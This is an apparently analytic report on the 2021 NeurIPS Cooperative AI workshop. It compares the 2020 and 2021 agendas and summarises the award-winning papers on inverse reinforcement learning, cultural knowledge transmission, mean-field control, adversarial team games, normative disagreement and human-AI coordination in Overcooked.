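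The sixth talk, Ariel Procaccia's *Democracy and the Pursuit of Randomness*, did not involve AI agents. Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, discussed how to choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lottery. Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random and then pick a panel from those who volunteer. He wanted the panel to resemble the population and every volunteer to have a fair chance of joining it, but these aims conflict. Suppose half the population went to university, but 80 of the 100 volunteers did. An equal lottery for ten seats would give graduates eight of them on average. Reserving five seats for each group would match the population, but it would give each graduate a 1 in 16 chance and each non-graduate a 1 in 4 chance.

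Many different panels can satisfy overlapping quotas for age, region and education. An algorithm can choose among them at random in a way that makes people's chances of being selected as equal as the quotas allow. Procaccia's group released its system, Panelot, as open-source software, and assembly organisers have used it. The talk fits the 2020 definition of Cooperative AI, which covers software that helps people cooperate, but it fits neither axis very well.

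Bullard then moderated an hour-long live discussion with Allan Dafoe, Fei Fang, Chris Amato and Elizabeth Adams. Fang, of Carnegie Mellon, combines machine learning with game theory for uses such as security and conservation. Amato, of Northeastern University, works on planning and learning for teams of robots. Adams advised on AI ethics at Stanford. The NeurIPS page for *Panel Discussion* lists the participants but has no abstract. Hadfield closed the day with live remarks, for which the programme gives no topic.

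### The two agendas side by side

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisers** | Nine, including a political scientist and a law professor | Five, all machine learning researchers |
| **Sponsors** | DeepMind, Knowledge 4 All Foundation, Partnership on AI | DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation, Schwartz Reisman Institute |
| **Invited speakers** | Two computer scientists, a political scientist, a law professor, a researcher on AI ethics | Five computer scientists, an economic psychologist |
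| **Stated aims** | Build agents that can cooperate; use machine learning to help groups cooperate; study the downsides | Give AI systems incentives to cooperate; coordinate once the incentives exist |
| **Topics called for** | Ten, including commitment, bargaining, institutions and trust | Eleven: all of the 2020 topics, some merged, plus equilibrium computation and human-AI coordination |
| **Papers listed** | 24 | 35 |

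The paper counts come from the foundation's website and include each year's four award winners. The growth is a little smaller than it looks, because 26 papers had numbered posters in 2020.

Much of the agenda carried over from 2020. The 2021 statement uses the same basic idea of agents looking for ways "to jointly improve their welfare" and names all four capabilities from the 2020 paper. The organisers dropped no topics from the call for papers, but they merged trust and reputation with team formation. They also widened the topic on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, to include human cooperation in general.

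Law and political science had two of the five invited speakers in 2020 and none of the six in 2021. In 2020 James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies conflict, and Hadfield, a law professor, each gave a keynote, and Dafoe opened the workshop in a half-hour session with Thore Graepel. In 2021 Dafoe was on the panel and Hadfield gave only the closing remarks. Disarmament, the first global challenge listed in the 2020 statement, was missing from the 2021 list. The paragraph on the Cooperative AI Foundation's page that announces 2021 speakers from "political science, economics, and law" was copied from the year before.

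The numbers are too small to prove that anyone planned this. The 2021 panel was actually more varied than the 2020 one, whose four members were all computer scientists. The call for papers had also listed the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who does not appear in the final programme. A few accepted or declined invitations could explain most of the difference.

The change may still have had a drawback. In her 2020 keynote, *The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation*, Hadfield had argued that preferences, incentives to coordinate and deals between two parties cannot explain human cooperation by themselves. People also rely on rules that third parties enforce, as when a whole village shuns a man who cheated one neighbour. The two axes of 2021 look a lot like the framework she found inadequate. Institutions stayed in the statement and the list of topics, but judging by the talks' titles and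 abstracts, none of the six speakers made third-party enforcement a main subject.

Coordination with unfamiliar partners was already part of the 2020 workshop, although the axis it fell under in 2021 was new. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a keynote in 2020 on "Collaboration without Pre-coordination", according to that year's workshop timetable. The subject became more prominent in 2021. The 2020 call had no topic for it, whereas the 2021 call named zero-shot coordination and the statement gave it as the main example for half the workshop. Having Foerster among the organisers probably helped.

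The third apparent change concerns harm. In the longer 2020 statement, on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, the organisers asked researchers to study the downsides of cooperative skills, "such as exclusion, collusion, and coercion". Neither the full 2021 statement nor the shorter version in NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI* includes a similar request. The 2021 statement also omits a passage about building human norms and ethics into cooperative arrangements, although it adds fairness to the list of relevant fields.

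The omission is real, but its importance is easy to overstate. *Workshop* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), the first event's entry on the NeurIPS website, already had a shorter statement without the sentence on downsides. Neither year's list of topics included harm, so even in 2020 the organisers raised the subject without specifically inviting papers on it. The foundation also kept the concern in its grant criteria. Still, a researcher who first met the field through the 2021 call would not have learned that studying the downsides was part of it.

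## The award-winning papers and what the accepted work covered

The organisers named four of the 35 accepted papers as best papers and gave each a 15-minute spotlight talk at the end of the day. In all four, the agents that have to cooperate share a goal, although the 2020 agenda had recommended more work on mixed motives.

### Learning from a partner

A helper that doesn't know what its partner wants can try to infer it from the partner's behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The basic difficulty is that many goals explain the same behaviour. For example, someone indifferent to every outcome could behave in any way, so no observation can rule out indifference.

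*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoffs but only the human knows what earns them. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, asked how much more a helper could learn by changing the situation its partner faces.

Suppose a person wants something from one of three rooms, A, B or C, and the helper can keep only two doors unlocked at a time. If the helper unlocks A and B and the person goes to A, it learns that A is at least as good as B. It would learn nothing about C from watching the same choice a hundred more times, but it would if it unlocked A and C and watched which one the person chose.

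In the paper's version, the helper announces its policy before each episode and the partner responds. If the helper could create any environment it liked, it could always create one in which the partner's best response reveals the goal completely, apart from details of scale that don't affect any choice. Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that no real helper has that much power, so they also give a practical algorithm. It keeps every goal that fits the partner's behaviour so far, picks one at random and acts as if it were true. The partner's response then eliminates more of the wrong goals.

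They tested this on a 7×7 grid where two agents jointly move a cart to collect rewards worth 1, 2 and 3. The partner steers, and the helper unlocks two of the four doors around the cart at each step without knowing where the rewards are. After a few episodes, the helper lost much less reward per episode than one that had learned from a single environment. The result also held in randomly generated problems with 200 states, and when the partner made mistakes.

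The partner in these tests was a program that knew the helper's policy in advance, which a person usually wouldn't. The paper, published at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, also deals with the vertical problem, which is near the edge of the field as the 2020 agenda defined it.

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied how people pass on what they know through written messages. They recruited 80 people online and arranged them in ten chains of eight "generations". Each person played ten simple video games, with two lives per game, and after each game left a message for the next person in the chain. They could write a new message or edit the one they had received. Part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did, so they had a reason to be helpful.

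The first generation completed almost 20 levels on average across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before (standard error 0.42), or between ten and eleven more by the eighth. Players also needed about four fewer key presses per completed level with each generation (95% interval 0.4 to 7.3). The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Concrete statements about how a game worked or what to do were most clearly linked to the next player's success.

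Only six of the 80 players had played any of the games before, so the messages are the obvious explanation for the improvement. The experiment doesn't show that language was necessary, because no chain passed on knowledge another way, such as through replays. Progress was also easy to preserve because the message was editable, and a player who learned nothing could leave it unchanged.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. The two groups learned at about the same rate per life, and games that were hard for one were usually hard for the other (a correlation of 0.87). This comparison is less reliable than the main result because the solo players came from an earlier study with different pay, and they restarted from the level they had reached, whereas each new generation started from the first level.

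All the players were human. The paper's stated relevance to AI was that AI systems did not yet use language to pass down knowledge. That claim is out of date. By 2024 the foundation's own contest used language models, which can read and write such messages. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), co-written by the workshop organiser Jakob Foerster, studied cultural accumulation in reinforcement learning agents.

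### Replacing many agents with one

The other two winners deal with problems that are too large to solve directly. A fleet of 100 taxis, each either busy or free, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. But if the taxis are interchangeable, a planner needs only the number of free taxis, which has 101 possible values.

Mean field control goes further by finding a good policy for one representative taxi and giving it to the whole fleet. This works because individual luck mostly cancels out in a large fleet, so the planner can predict the proportion of free taxis. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) used this approach for identical agents. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues extended it to several classes of agent, such as the different types of vehicle in a ride-hailing service, in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*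 (2021).

They proved a limit on the error. With N agents in total and N_k agents in class k, the error is at most a constant times (1/N) × Σ√N_k, where the sum runs over the classes. If there are K classes of equal size, each has N/K members and the expression simplifies to √(K/N):

| Agents | 4 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| **400** | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **10,000** | 0.02 | 0.10 |

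These figures show how fast the limit falls as the number of agents grows, halving when there are four times as many. The figures are not percentages, because the constant depends on the problem, including how many states and actions each agent has. With 100 agents in 100 classes, each agent is the only one in its class, so there is nothing to average.

A small class can also cause problems when agents respond to proportions within each class, rather than to each class's share of the whole population as in the formula above. The sum then becomes Σ1/√N_k. Four ambulances in a fleet of 10,000 vehicles add 1/√4, or 0.5, however many taxis there are, because four vehicles are too few to have a predictable average. Under the first formula they would add only 0.0002.

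The proof also has a demanding condition, that γ × (1 + a + b(2 + a)) must be below 1. Here γ is again the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before, a measures how strongly agents' choices respond to the crowd, and b measures how strongly the crowd affects what happens to them. If a and b are both 0.1, γ must be below about 0.76, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 7% of an immediate one. The method may still work for agents that plan further ahead, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, and the main text reports no experiments. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2022.

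Mondal and colleagues assume that all agents want to maximise the average reward of the whole population. A taxi company might want that, but drivers who compete for fares might not.

*Public Information Representation for Adversarial Team Games* (Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) is about much smaller teams. The team members face an opponent and can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during play, like the defenders in bridge or two poker players who collude against a third. Treating the partners as a single player would be wrong, because that player would see both hands.

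The paper's solution is an imaginary coordinator who knows only what all the team's members know. The coordinator issues an instruction for every card a player might hold, such as "raise with a king, otherwise fold", instead of choosing a single action. The player then looks at the card and obeys. Because the coordinator never needs to see the card, the game becomes an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, for which good algorithms already exist. Carminati and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of the new game gives the team its best possible plan in the original one.

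The drawback is the number of instructions, which is Aˢ for A actions and S possible private states. With two actions, there are 8 instructions for three cards but 8,192 for 13 cards, and the number multiplies with every decision.

Some of the growth is avoidable. If a player raises, the coordinator can rule out every card for which the instruction was to fold. In a test game with two actions, three private states and 14 rounds, this reduced the number of positions from 1.88 trillion to 8.4 million. The growth is still steep. Three-player Kuhn poker is a tiny game in which each player gets one card and the betting allows one raise. When the opponent plays first, the converted version has 2,890 positions with three card ranks and 251,576 with five.

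The method found the correct value in every poker test but took longer than an existing algorithm. Carminati and colleagues attribute the difference to programming language, since they used Python and the existing algorithm used C++. That is plausible, but the paper didn't demonstrate a practical gain in speed. Later papers continued to use its idea. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) developed the same conversion, and *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) used a coordinator who issues instructions of this kind.

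This is an odd paper to honour at a workshop on cooperation. The partners share a goal, but they are in pure conflict with their opponent, and the experiments are about collusion, one of the harms in the 2020 agenda.

### When each side has its own idea of fairness

Mixed motives did appear among the papers that didn't win. One of the best examples is *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021). Its co-authors include Allan Dafoe and the later trustee Jesse Clifton. Two players want to go to a concert together:

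| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both would rather attend either concert together than go alone. Row prefers Bach and can argue that it gives the higher total payoff, 5 against 4. Column prefers Stravinsky and can argue that the worse-off player then gets 2 instead of 1. They could also toss a coin, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. This maximises the product of their average payoffs (4.5, against 4 for either concert), a standard of fairness that goes back to the mathematician John Nash.

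Each of these rules is reasonable and impartial. But if Row's designers chose to maximize the total payoff and Column's designers chose to protect the worse-off player, Row goes to Bach, Column goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods known for producing cooperation. The first accounts for how the other agent learns, and the second is a form of tit-for-tat that follows a chosen rule of fairness and punishes defection. They began with two games that each had a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in them.

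The next experiments used a repeated version of the concert game and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Agents trained separately under the same rule did slightly worse than agents trained together, and agents with different rules did much worse. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook play based on a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

The proposed remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable rules. If its partner seems to be following another rule in the set, the agent picks again at random instead of punishing. In the concert game, this prevented most failures as long as the two agents' sets shared a rule.

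But an agent that accepts either rule will end up following the preferred rule of a partner that accepts only one. Designers therefore have a reason to make their agents stubborn, and if both sides do this, the original disagreement returns. Choosing how flexible to be is itself a bargaining problem, much like deciding whether to swerve in Chicken. The remedy also depends on a list of rules written in advance and on each agent knowing the other's payoffs, which real negotiators often hide.

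### Practising with a varied crowd

The workshop's other theme was coordination. In the cooking game Overcooked, private habits cause the same problem as in the lever game. Agents trained only with copies of themselves may learn to use one particular pot. When a person fills a different pot, an agent with this habit stands and waits.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, tried to prevent this by training an agent with a deliberately varied group of partners. Each partner gets the usual reward for serving soup, plus a bonus for actions that the group rarely takes. The bonus raises the entropy, or unpredictability, of the group's average behaviour. For example, if two cooks both always use the left pot, the entropy is 0, but if one always uses the left pot and the other always uses the right, their average is 50–50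 and the entropy is about 0.69, the maximum for two options.

Two cooks who each choose a pot by tossing a coin would also score 0.69, so the bonus doesn't distinguish a variety of strategies from randomness. The reward for soup should limit the randomness, because a cook who acts at random won't serve much, but in the paper's own video one trained cook still drops an onion in a random spot.

The final agent then practises with the whole group, including earlier and less skilled versions of its members. It practises most often with the partners it does worst with, because otherwise it could get a good average score by doing well with the easy ones and neglecting the rest.

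Zhao and colleagues tested the agent in five kitchen layouts. When paired with a program trained to imitate human players, it scored higher than every other method in all five. Two of the other methods came from papers co-written by the workshop organisers Foerster and Edward Hughes. Hughes's method used ten partners, twice as many as the new method.

The researchers also tested the agent with real players recruited online. Averaged over the layouts, it again did best, and it scored about as well with people as people did with each other. In one layout it carried soup clockwise or anticlockwise depending on where the person was standing, while agents from two older methods used only one direction. This is good evidence for the method, although the games lasted one minute and took place in small kitchens, and the human scores for the two older methods came from an earlier study.

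### What kinds of game the 35 papers studied

Sorting the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of papers by kind of game, mostly from the titles, gives a rough picture:

| Kind of game | Papers | Typical subjects | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared goal** | 19 | Human-robot teamwork, communication, training large groups | 3 |
| **Team against an opponent** | 2 | Poker, a game of hidden identities | 1 |
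| **Mixed motives** | 8 | Bargaining, traffic conflicts, collective action, regulation | 0 |
| **General or unclear** | 6 | Reviews, learning theory, interpretability | 0 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A paper on assigning reviewers fairly counts as mixed-motive here because several parties want the same good reviewers, and a paper on repairing people's trust in robots counts as shared-goal.

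Chance could easily explain why no mixed-motive paper won an award. If the organisers had drawn four winners at random from the 35 papers, they would have missed all eight mixed-motive papers about one time in three. Even if all six unclear papers were also about mixed motives, a random draw would have missed all 14 about one time in nine. The awards are therefore weak evidence that the organisers favoured shared goals. The accepted papers are better evidence of what researchers were working on, and more than twice as many of them covered shared goals as mixed motives.
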